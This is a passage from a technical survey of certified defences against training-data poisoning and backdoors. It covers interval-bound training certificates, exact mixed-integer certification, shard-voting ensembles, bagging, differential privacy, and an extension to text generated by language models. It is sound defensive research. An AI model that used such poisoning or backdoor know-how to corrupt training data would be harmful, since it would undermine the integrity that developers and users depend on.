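The order of the examples, the starting weights and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) stay fixed. The attacker may know all of these but can change only the data. A certificate therefore applies to one random seed, and anyone who reshuffles the examples and trains again needs a new certificate. Sosnin and colleagues say they could relax these assumptions, but only with more computation and looser results.

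Once the method has a box $\Theta$ that contains $M(D')$ for every permitted dataset $D'$, it can use the inequality from the first section to search over weights instead of datasets. The inequality holds because every checkpoint $M(D')$ is a point in $\Theta$, so even the worst permitted dataset cannot produce a checkpoint that violates the property more badly than the worst point in $\Theta$ does. The method therefore doesn't have to check each dataset separately. There are about 230 trillion ways to choose ten examples out of 128, before counting what the attacker could put in their place.

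### One training step

The box starts with zero width, because the starting weights are known. Each training step then widens it in four stages.

The first stage uses interval arithmetic to bound the values the network computes for each example in the batch, over all weights in the current box. Sosnin and colleagues also compute linear bounds, which tend to be tighter than interval bounds for deep networks and looser for shallow, wide ones. For each value, they keep the tighter of the two bounds.

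The second stage bounds each example's gradient. In ordinary training, the gradient for a weight is the value entering that weight multiplied by a signal passed back from the loss. Here the value and the signal are both intervals. A ReLU passes the signal back unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise, so if the input's interval includes both positive and negative values, the method multiplies the signal by the interval $[0, 1]$. This gives a lower limit $\delta_i^L$ and an upper limit $\delta_i^U$ on every entry of example $i$'s gradient.

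The third stage finds the worst average gradient that the attacker could cause. For a batch of $b$ examples, the upper limit $G^U$ depends on the kind of change. In this table, $\mathrm{top}_m$ is the sum of the $m$ largest numbers in a list, and $\tilde{\delta}_i^U$ is the upper limit on the gradient of the $i$th example if the attacker shifts that example.

| Permitted change | Upper limit on the average gradient |
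|---|---|
| Remove up to $k$ examples | $\frac{1}{b-k}\,\mathrm{top}_{b-k}\{\delta_i^U\}$ |
| Shift up to $k$ examples slightly | $\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i \delta_i^U + \mathrm{top}_k\{\tilde{\delta}_i^U - \delta_i^U\}\right)$ |
| Replace up to $k$ examples with anything | $\frac{1}{b}\left(\mathrm{top}_{b-k}\{\delta_i^U\} + k\kappa\right)$ |

The lower limit $G^L$ comes from the same formulas with the smallest values in place of the largest.

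The last row requires a change to the training procedure, because an arbitrary example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Training must clip every entry of every example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so that each new example changes each entry of the sum by at most $\kappa$. Many training procedures clip the length of the whole gradient instead, but clipping each entry fits a box better. The certificate applies only to runs that clip this way. The other two kinds of change need no clipping.

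The fourth stage updates the box:

$$\theta^L \leftarrow \theta^L - \alpha G^U, \qquad \theta^U \leftarrow \theta^U - \alpha G^L.$$

The final box is valid by induction. The first box contains the starting weights. If the box before a step contains the weights reached by training on a permitted dataset, then that dataset's average gradient lies between $G^L$ and $G^U$, so the box after the step contains the updated weights.

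Each stage overestimates what an attacker can do. The method chooses the worst $k$ examples separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker must choose one set for all the weights. It also allows $k$ altered examples in every batch. This covers an attacker who can alter only $k$ examples in total and might put them all in one batch, but also far stronger attackers.

### Two updates of a one-weight model

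Suppose a model predicts the same number $w$ for every input. Its loss on an example with label $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, so the gradient is $w - y$. A batch holds ten examples, five with label 0.4 and five with label 0.6. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, training clips gradients at 1, and the attacker may replace one example.

At $w = 0$ the gradients are −0.4 and −0.6. They average −0.5, so training on the original data moves $w$ to 0.25. To push the average gradient up, the attacker removes an example with gradient −0.6 and inserts one with gradient 1. To push it down, the attacker removes an example with gradient −0.4 and inserts one with gradient −1:

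$$G^U = \frac{5(-0.4) + 4(-0.6) + 1}{10} = -0.34, \qquad G^L = \frac{4(-0.4) + 5(-0.6) - 1}{10} = -0.56.$$

The new weight therefore lies between 0.17 and 0.28. The attacker can reach both ends, so the box is exact.

Suppose the second update uses the same batch. The method now returns $[0.214, 0.484]$, but the attacker can only reach weights between 0.264 and 0.434. The gradient $w - y$ rises with $w$, so a larger weight has a larger gradient subtracted from it. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence. It subtracts the lowest possible gradient from the highest possible weight, although only the lowest weight could have produced that gradient.

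As a result, the box can never shrink. Each step adds $\alpha(G^U - G^L)$ to its width, even when training brings all the possible runs closer together. After five updates on this batch, the box is 1.32 wide, while the true range is 0.23 wide and would stay below 0.25 however long training continued.

### What an exact calculation gains

Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The data were 128 points from two interlocking crescents, known as half-moons. They trained a classifier with 10 weights for 14 updates to tell the crescents apart, and the attacker could flip one label.

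The whole training run can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker flips its label, and others record which examples contribute to the gradient at each step. Constraints encode every multiplication and update. Solving the program for the minimum and maximum of each weight gives the smallest box that contains all possible checkpoints. Looser versions let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, or replace products of unknowns with linear bounds.

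| Method | Yes-or-no variables | Products | Total width of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | interval limits | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear program | fractional | linear limits | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Quadratic program | fractional | exact | 201.9 | 33,157 s |
| Mixed-integer linear program | exact | linear limits | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | exact | exact | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

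The exact box was 22 times narrower than the interval box but took about 1,500 times as long to compute. Nearly all of the narrowing came from keeping the yes-or-no choices exact, and keeping only the products exact barely helped.

Flipping a single label allows only 128 possible attacks, so they could check the answer by retraining on each one. For every weight, some flip produced the lowest value the exact box allows, and some flip produced the highest. The box still failed to certify a few points whose classification no flip could change, because it also contains combinations of weights that no single flip produces.

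Splitting the run into pieces was not a good compromise. Solving one update at a time gave a total width of 198.5. Solving five at a time reduced the width to 52.2 but took 15 hours, far longer than solving the whole run at once.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts both training and the final test into one program, which maximizes the number of test errors directly instead of using a box. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a real attack, and the solver's upper bound on the number of errors is a certificate. When an attack causes as many errors as the bound allows, the answer is exact, which makes this the first method for gradient-based training that is both sound and complete.

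All the experiments used a single linear layer. In the largest, the model predicted diabetes progression in 320 patients from 10 measurements, and an attacker could shift 50 of the labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the attack that increases the training loss the most, and under that attack the loss oscillated instead of settling. On the half-moons dataset with 100 examples, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for five or fewer flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a sound but possibly inexact limit. Earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy on all these problems, because one altered example has a large effect on a small dataset.

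The formulation also covers networks with ReLUs, but it needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, for each example in the batch, at each training step. A network with 100 ReLUs, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 1,000 examples, would need about 100 million such variables. Sosnin and colleagues present their method as a way to study optimal attacks and find where faster methods lose precision.

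### Case studies with intervals

The larger experiments all use the interval version. Their settings have something in common:

| Task | What the run trains | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | a small network | up to 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | a linear classifier | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | the last dense layer | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles | the fully connected layers | 10,000 | 2 |
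| Film reviews | a small network on GPT-2 embeddings | all 40,000 | 3 |

Large batches dilute the altered examples, and the box can widen fewer times when training makes few passes over the data. The digit classifier, for example, was trained for only three updates. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than people normally use.

#### Household electricity

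This dataset has about two million readings, and the main network had one hidden layer of 50 units. The certificate was an upper limit on the network's mean squared error. The limit loosened when the attacker could alter more examples or shift them further, and when the network was wider or deeper. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the limit loosen faster. The limit remained informative even when the attacker could shift all 10,000 examples in a batch. Each example could move only slightly, so this guarantee is much weaker than one against arbitrary data.

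Sosnin and colleagues also tested the certificates against real attacks. In one, the attacker replaced part of each batch with copies of a target reading with random labels, to stop the network from learning its true label. The error always stayed well within the certified limits. Because the attack was random, a better-designed one might have come closer to them.

#### Handwritten digits

Here the attacker could flip labels but not alter images, and the classifier used 32 features computed from the images alone. The interval method beat a smoothing method for linear models when the attacker could flip only a few labels. Levine and Feizi's voting method gave stronger guarantees in every setting tested, but it needed 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds.

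The guarantees are weak partly because the task has ten classes. The usual loss for choosing among several classes converts scores into probabilities, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on this step. Guarantees were stronger for yes-or-no questions and numerical predictions. This suggests that they would be weak for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position.

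#### Retinal scans

Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans that showed drusen, the rarest abnormality. They then fine-tuned only the last dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with the drusen scans.

The certified accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack could cause. It fell to the accuracy of the pre-trained model once the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans in each batch, or a fifth of the drusen scans. Beyond that point, a hospital would get a better guarantee by skipping the fine-tuning. If the attacker could alter images but not labels, the certified accuracy fell to the same level once about 500 images could be shifted by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel.

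They also considered backdoors, where the attacker can alter both the training data and the images shown to the finished model. The certified accuracy then fell below 50% when pixels could change by only 0.009, even with no poisoned training data. The pre-training had included a step to make the network less sensitive to input changes, so a network without that step might have done worse.

#### Steering angles

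The last driving test used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The network first trained on five videos. Its fully connected layers then trained on a sixth, filmed in difficult light, while an attacker could shift some of the recorded angles. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of altered angles, and rose much faster when the attacker could shift each angle further.

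#### Running time

The method needs little computation compared with exact certification. Sosnin and colleagues report that it typically needs less than twice the computation of ordinary training, and their measurements mostly agree. An update took 53 seconds instead of 42 for steering angles and 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 for electricity, but 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for retinal scans, nearly ten times as long.

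### When every example may change

None of these budgets comes close to a fine-tuner's control over the data. But the formula for replaced examples still works when $k$ equals the batch size $b$. No original example remains, so $G^U = \kappa$ and $G^L = -\kappa$, whatever the network looks like. After $N$ plain gradient steps, every weight lies in the interval

$$\theta_{0,i} - \alpha N \kappa \;\le\; \theta_i \;\le\; \theta_{0,i} + \alpha N \kappa.$$

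This box contains the result of training on any dataset. Assuming a fixed order loses no generality here, because the same examples in another order are another dataset. If a property holds throughout the box, statement (c) is true for every run with these limits on its learning rate, steps and gradients. For the toy model in the first section, with its learning rate cut to 0.5, the box is $[0.5, 1.5]$, which gives the same answer as before.

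The box can be large for real networks. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker computed such boxes for small classifiers on top of language models. A typical run had 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of 0.1, so each weight could move by up to 0.5. The weighted sum in a unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1 could then shift by up to 500.

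#### From altered data to unseen data

They instead wanted the boxes to bound the generalization gap, which is the amount by which a model's average loss on new examples exceeds its average loss on its training examples. A classic way to bound this gap is to show that training is stable, meaning that replacing any one training example would barely change the model's losses. If training is stable, the model's low training loss cannot be the result of memorizing those examples.

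The box for a budget of one replacement gives an upper limit on $\epsilon(S)$, the largest change in loss that replacing one example of dataset $S$ can cause. This limit applies only to $S$, but the expected gap is an average over all the datasets that someone might have collected, and another dataset might be much less stable.

To connect them, the method takes the worst stability over every possible dataset $S^*$, with a discount for datasets that differ more from $S$:

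$$B(S) = \sup_{S^*} \; \epsilon(S^*)\, e^{-\eta\, d(S, S^*)},$$

where $d(S, S^*)$ is the number of examples that differ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the discount. Replacing one example of $S$ changes every distance by at most one, so it changes $B(S)$ by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. A quantity that depends so weakly on each example is unlikely to stray far from its typical value, so a single dataset is enough to estimate it. With probability at least $1 - p$ over the choice of $S$, a dataset of $n$ examples gives

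$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; B(S)\, \exp\left(\eta\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{p}} + \tfrac{n\eta^2}{8}\right).$$

Setting $\eta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ makes the exponential factor independent of $n$. For $p = 0.05$ it is about 3.9.

We still need to bound $B(S)$, which involves datasets at every distance from $S$. If $S^*$ differs from $S$ in at most $k$ examples, then replacing one more example gives a dataset that differs from $S$ in at most $k+1$. The box for a budget of $k+1$ contains the checkpoints trained on both datasets, so the interval bounds on the loss within that box also bound the difference between their losses.

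A dataset may also have nothing in common with $S$. The whole-dataset box covers this case with a single limit $M$ on how much any loss can vary. Without a finite $M$, the method gives no bound. This box alone is enough for a sound result, and boxes for smaller budgets tighten it.

#### How tight the bounds are

For the language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained classifiers to recognize hate speech in 500 tweets. The inputs were fixed embeddings from Google's Gemma-4-E2B, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 16 units. Computing bounds from 100 budgets took about two seconds.

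They describe the resulting bounds as having "reasonable tightness" but give no figure for it in the text. Across all their experiments, they report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods. On the half-moons dataset, a competing bound based on numerical estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap, so it was not a valid bound. Smaller clipping limits tightened the certified bounds for the language-model classifiers. In a similar test on photographs, the bounds became looser as layers were added.

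A tight bound on the generalization gap gives little information about the whole-dataset box. With 500 examples and $\eta = 1/\sqrt{500}$, the discount for a dataset that differs in 499 of them is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so even a very large $M$ adds almost nothing to the bound there. $M$ matters more in the correction for limited sample size, which the method adds because it estimates average losses from only 500 validation examples. With 100 budgets, this correction is about 4% of $M$. It is then multiplied by 3.9, so the final bound cannot be below about 15% of $M$.

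A bound of 0.5 on the gap would therefore imply an $M$ of at most about 3.3. That would be a respectable generalization bound, but it would not certify any individual answer. In a yes-or-no task with the usual loss, an answer is wrong once its loss passes 0.69, and a range of 3.3 allows losses well above that.

An appendix to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* gives a bound that uses only the whole-dataset box and covers the gap of the one model actually trained, rather than an average. The bound multiplies the largest variation in any example's loss by $1 + \sqrt{2n\ln(1/p)}$, which is about 56 for 500 examples and $p = 0.05$, and adds a smaller term. With those values, the first term stays below 1 only if no dataset can change any example's loss by more than about 0.018.

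For these classifiers, a tighter box would still not establish statement (c) if the property is accuracy at the task they are learning, because someone could reverse all the training labels. A run long enough to teach an untrained classifier to recognize hate speech is generally also long enough to teach it the opposite, and the whole-dataset box has to contain both results. The box can only certify a property that the starting checkpoint already has by a margin too large for the run to erase.

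## Certifying predictions by training on separate parts of the data and voting

The first certified defence against poisoning, from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), limits how badly a model can do on average. The defender discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data. The attacker may add poisoned examples, up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the number of clean ones.

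Their bound compares the trained model with any fixed reference model $\theta$. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the reference model's. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed that total either. For $n$ clean examples, this gives

$$\text{average clean loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta, x, y),$$

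where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $F$ contains every example that the outlier filter would let through. The right-hand side does not depend on what the attacker adds, and the defender can search for the reference model that makes it smallest.

The argument assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. This is true for the linear classifiers tested, because their loss is convex and so every local minimum is global. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum and invalidate the bound. The bound also assumes that the filter removes few important clean examples and that the loss on training data is close to the loss on new data.

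Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish, with poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data. Those figures rely on a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows. When the filter estimated the centres from poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error on the digits to 40%.

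A valid bound on the average error does not guarantee any individual prediction. An attacker can cause a chosen image to be misclassified while the overall error stays below 7%. Statement (b) from the first section requires a separate guarantee for each prediction.

### One example, one shard, one vote

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation trains one model on each of $S$ shards of the data and takes a vote. It gives that guarantee for any kind of model, without analysing training. A hash function turns each example into a whole number that determines its shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $S$. An example's shard depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move it by adding or removing others.

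Suppose the attacker inserts or removes one example. Only one shard changes, so only one model changes, although the attacker may control that model completely. At worst, its vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, which shrinks the gap by two. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their vote counts, the prediction therefore survives any $k$ changes as long as

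$$v_1 - v_2 \;\ge\; 2k + 1.$$

For example, if 100 shards split 70, 20 and 10 among three classes, the gap is 50 and the certified radius is at least 24. After the 24 most damaging changes, the leader is still ahead by 46 to 44. A 25th change ties them at 45. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in a fixed list, so the radius is 25 if the leader comes before the runner-up and 24 otherwise.

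Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may hash to a different shard, which could change two votes. A radius of 24 therefore covers only 12 replaced examples.

If the attacker can change labels but not images, the method can assign examples to shards by image alone. A relabelled example then stays in the same shard, so the change counts once instead of twice. Because the attacker can't change the images, every model can also use all of them without their labels. Levine and Feizi train a shared network on these unlabelled images to extract useful features, and then train a small classifier for each shard on top.

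### What the votes certified

They tested both versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the median certified radius, the budget at which half of the test images are still classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Attacker may change | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
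|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | anything | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | anything | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST | labels only | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | anything | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | anything | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | anything | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
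| GTSRB | labels only | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

More shards allow a larger gap but leave each model with less data. On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right only half the time still produce a vote that is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the models lose accuracy too quickly for voting to compensate. Going from 50 shards to 250 lowers the median radius from nine to five, and with 1,000 shards the vote is right on only 44.5% of images.

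With 50 CIFAR-10 images per shard, models trained from scratch averaged 23% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the shared features averaged 76%. Fine-tuning has a similar advantage because a pre-trained model already has useful features, but the guarantee then holds only if nobody poisoned the pre-training data.

Training the ensemble takes little compute because each example goes to only one model. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. But every prediction requires running all of them.

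### How few examples a learner needs

Even a unanimous vote has a gap of only $S$, so the certified radius $k$ is below $S/2$ (or equal to it, if ties favour the leader). If each shard holds $m$ examples, the training set has $n = Sm$ examples, and

$$\frac{k}{n} \;<\; \frac{S/2}{Sm} \;=\; \frac{1}{2m}.$$

With 1,000 examples per shard, the certificate can cover at most 0.05% of the data, or 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. With 50 per shard, the limit is 1%, or 600 of MNIST's 60,000 images. The median radius of 448 is about three-quarters of that limit, so certifying much more requires training useful models on fewer examples per shard.

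Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that a limit of this form applies to every defence, including those that do not vote. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs $m$ clean examples to classify a given input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $n/m$ changes to a training set of $n$ examples. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

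One proven case is pure memorisation, where there are $M$ possible inputs with unrelated labels. A learner can know an input's label only if that input appears in its data, which takes a number of examples proportional to $M$. In a dataset of $n$ examples, each input appears about $n/M$ times. An attacker who relabels those copies controls the prediction for that input, and no defence can recover the true label from the other examples.

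They also prove the conjecture for classes that form perfectly separated clusters and for classes with Gaussian distributions. These proofs use a more general argument about two plausible data distributions that imply different answers for the same input. If the distributions differ by a fraction $\delta$ of their probability, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing an average of $\delta n$ examples.

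If the conjecture is true, voting over shards comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues tested whether greater data efficiency helps in practice by training on more varied distortions of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the certified radius roughly doubled. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third as much, and the radius more than tripled.

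Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent exception, certified defences based on nearest neighbours, which classify an image by the labels of similar training images. These defences had tolerated far more poisoning than voting when low accuracy was acceptable, but they measured similarity with hand-designed image features. When they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same features on each shard, voting became about as robust as those defences, so the advantage had come from using a learner that needed less data.

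The ceiling is most severe when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to classifying nodes in a graph when only some nodes have labels. On a common dataset with seven classes, using 281 shards leaves about four labels in each and can certify at most 140 flips. With just 80 shards, accuracy already drops to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels.

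One remedy is to have each shard's model predict labels for additional nodes, then train on its most confident predictions. These predictions don't depend on labels from other shards, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. This significantly improved the guarantees on several datasets, though they still can't cover more flipped labels than half the number of shards.

### Getting more from each vote

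Plain voting assumes that changing a training example always takes a vote from the leading class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) weakens this assumption by training several models on each example. One of its CIFAR-10 experiments splits the data into 1,600 pieces and copies each piece into 32 of 1,600 overlapping training sets, one per model. Each model still trains on one-fiftieth of the data on average, as it would with 50 separate shards.

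One changed example now affects 32 models, which is again one-fiftieth of the votes. But the proof can account for how those models vote. Changing a model's vote can shift the gap by two if it votes for the leading class, by one if it votes for a third class, and not at all if it votes for the runner-up. The changed example can therefore do less damage unless all 32 models vote for the leading class. With a limit of ten changed examples, the share of test images certified rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, for 32 times as much training.

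*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two classes with the most votes. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher, so models that first chose another class still affect the result. In the example with 100 shards, if all ten models that chose the third class scored the leader above the runner-up, the leader wins the second round 80 to 20. Overturning that result takes at least 30 changes instead of 25. The proof must also rule out attacks that change which classes reach the second round.

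On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and a budget of 20, Rezaei and colleagues certified 47.6% of images, compared with 19.9% for the overlapping sets. Both methods used 32 models per original shard. Most of the gain came from averaging 32 training runs on each shard, since the second round added at most 3.7 percentage points on this dataset. This also fits the conjecture, because averaging makes better use of a shard's data.

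*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's vote. Other vote certificates treat each model as a black box and assume that a single altered example can change its vote. Suppose ten models agree and each needs 50 flipped labels to change its vote. An attacker must change five votes to force a tie, which takes 250 flipped labels, so the radius is 249, compared with four under the black-box assumption.

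They calculate these numbers for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that compares inputs through a fixed similarity function. With two classes and a strong enough penalty on complexity, the prediction depends only on the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, q_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 according to the label of training example $i$, and $q_i$ is its similarity to the new input. The similarities do not depend on the labels. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, and counting how many flips reverse the sign gives the exact radius.

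On CIFAR-10, one version of this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten shards and 173 with 1,000 shards. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's certificates stop at 500 flips, the most that 1,000 shards allow. The ceiling of $1/(2m)$ is therefore specific to black-box voting. These results do not refute the conjecture, because it depends on how many examples the best learner needs, whereas $m$ is the number of examples in each shard.

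These results cover label changes only. The CIFAR-10 networks also took features learned in advance as input and had one hidden layer with no nonlinearity. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the infinite-width prediction by on the order of $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ with high probability, so the certificate becomes exact only as the width grows. For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use the bounds that Sosnin and colleagues compute for a single training run.

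### Random subsets and random labels

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed shard. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves that its majority vote is also robust, because when few examples are poisoned, most small samples contain none of them. On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of test images against 100 examples modified, deleted or inserted. Levine and Feizi's method needs a budget of 200 to cover 100 modified examples. With 1,200 shards, it certifies 86.5% at that budget, so bagging does better on this measure.

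The order is reversed on CIFAR-10, where fixed shards certify over 46% of images against ten inserted examples, while bagging and similar random schemes certify less than 40%. The random schemes also estimate their vote shares by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that these chances accumulate when a service answers an unlimited number of queries.

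Another option is to randomise the labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the averaging idea from the section on smoothing to training labels. Its classifier is equivalent to flipping each label with a fixed probability, training on the result, and taking the most common prediction over many repetitions. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the outcome without repeated training. The paper presents this as the first classifier with a certificate for each prediction against any type of poisoning.

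Label smoothing had a median radius of 175 flips on CIFAR-10, less than half of the 392 that Levine and Feizi later reached with shards. The gap was wider for telling 1s from 7s. With 13,007 training labels, label smoothing certified less than 70% of images at 2,000 flips, while a special version of the shard method certified 95.5% at 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. This is close to the ceiling, which is 50% when a single label is enough to train each model.

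### Guarantees from private training

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training that protects the people whose data a model learns from. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set $B$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in B] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in B] + \delta.$$

The usual way to achieve this is to clip each example's gradient and add noise at every step. A model that barely depends on any one example is also hard to poison. Take the simplest case, $\delta = 0$. After $k$ changes, the probability $p_1$ of the leading class is still at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1$, and the runner-up's probability $p_2$ is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as

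$$k \;<\; \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, this certifies 14 changes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only one at $\varepsilon = 1$. Small values of $\varepsilon$ require more noise, which lowers accuracy.

This type of guarantee is also weaker because it concerns the most likely prediction over many random training runs, so any single run may still give the wrong answer. Some results do not cover individual predictions at all. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) traces this work to a 2019 certificate for overall accuracy, which researchers extended to single predictions in 2023. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the training algorithm itself must be private, so adding noise to test inputs is not a substitute.

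*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same mathematics against backdoors. It tracks the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$ instead of a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair, which lets it combine separate guarantees for training and prediction without losing much precision. In one example, it adds Gaussian noise to the inputs of a shard ensemble, and the certificate then covers small changes to the input as well as changes to the training data.

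Rose and Oprea combine bagging with noise on the training images, labels and test inputs. Their method can certify predictions against an attacker who changes a limited number of training examples, each by a small amount in any $\ell_p$ distance. Earlier bagging certificates did not cover such attackers.

### What a vote certificate covers

A vote certificate applies to the ensemble's prediction on one input. A certificate for a photograph does not cover the same photograph with a trigger pasted on, which needs its own. Separate certificates also allow for a different set of changes to the training data for each input. A real attacker has to choose one set, so fewer predictions can change at once than the separate certificates suggest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use an integer program to calculate how many can change. This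 collective limit is the relevant one for a property such as "accuracy on these 1,000 questions is at least 90%", although 900 separate certificates for correct answers would also be enough.

A model generates text through a long series of predictions, so certifying generated text requires a further extension. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) develops certificates for this case.

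The certificate provides no guarantee about the weights of any single model. The proof allows for the possibility that one poisoned example completely controls the model trained on its shard, so a developer who released one of the models would have no guarantee for it.

The ensemble's guarantee could carry over to a single model if the ensemble labels a fixed list of trusted inputs and every label has a certified radius of at least $k$. A new model trained only on that labeled list, with a fixed order and random seed, would then have exactly the same weights for every dataset within $k$ changes of the original. The argument fails if even one label has a smaller radius. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of test images are classified correctly but not certified at a budget of ten. Dropping such inputs from the list does not help, because an attacker's changes can also affect which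 inputs fail certification.

Fine-tuning all the models on one shared dataset also removes the guarantee, because a single bad example in it can affect every vote. To keep the guarantee, the ensemble's owner would have to split the new data into shards too, and the limit of half the number of shards would then apply to the original and new data combined.

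## Extending vote certificates to text generated by language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything written so far. Vote certificates for single labels do not account for this dependence. Suppose a set of shard models is writing "Add 2.3g of copper sulphate", and "2.3" would still win its vote after four changes to the training data. That guarantee assumes the models have already written "Add". If one changed example could turn "Add" into "Pipette", the models would vote on the quantity in a different context, and the four-change guarantee would no longer apply.

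Treating the whole reply as one label avoids this problem but spreads the votes over many different labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and replies from different models will rarely match word for word, even when they have the same meaning.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker address both problems by separating two properties. Let $F_D(x)$ be the ensemble's reply to prompt $x$ after training on dataset $D$. The reply is stable for a budget $k$ if

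$$\forall D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le k: \; F_{D'}(x) = F_D(x),$$

and it is valid with respect to a harmful output $h$ if

$$\forall D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le k: \; F_{D'}(x) \ne h.$$

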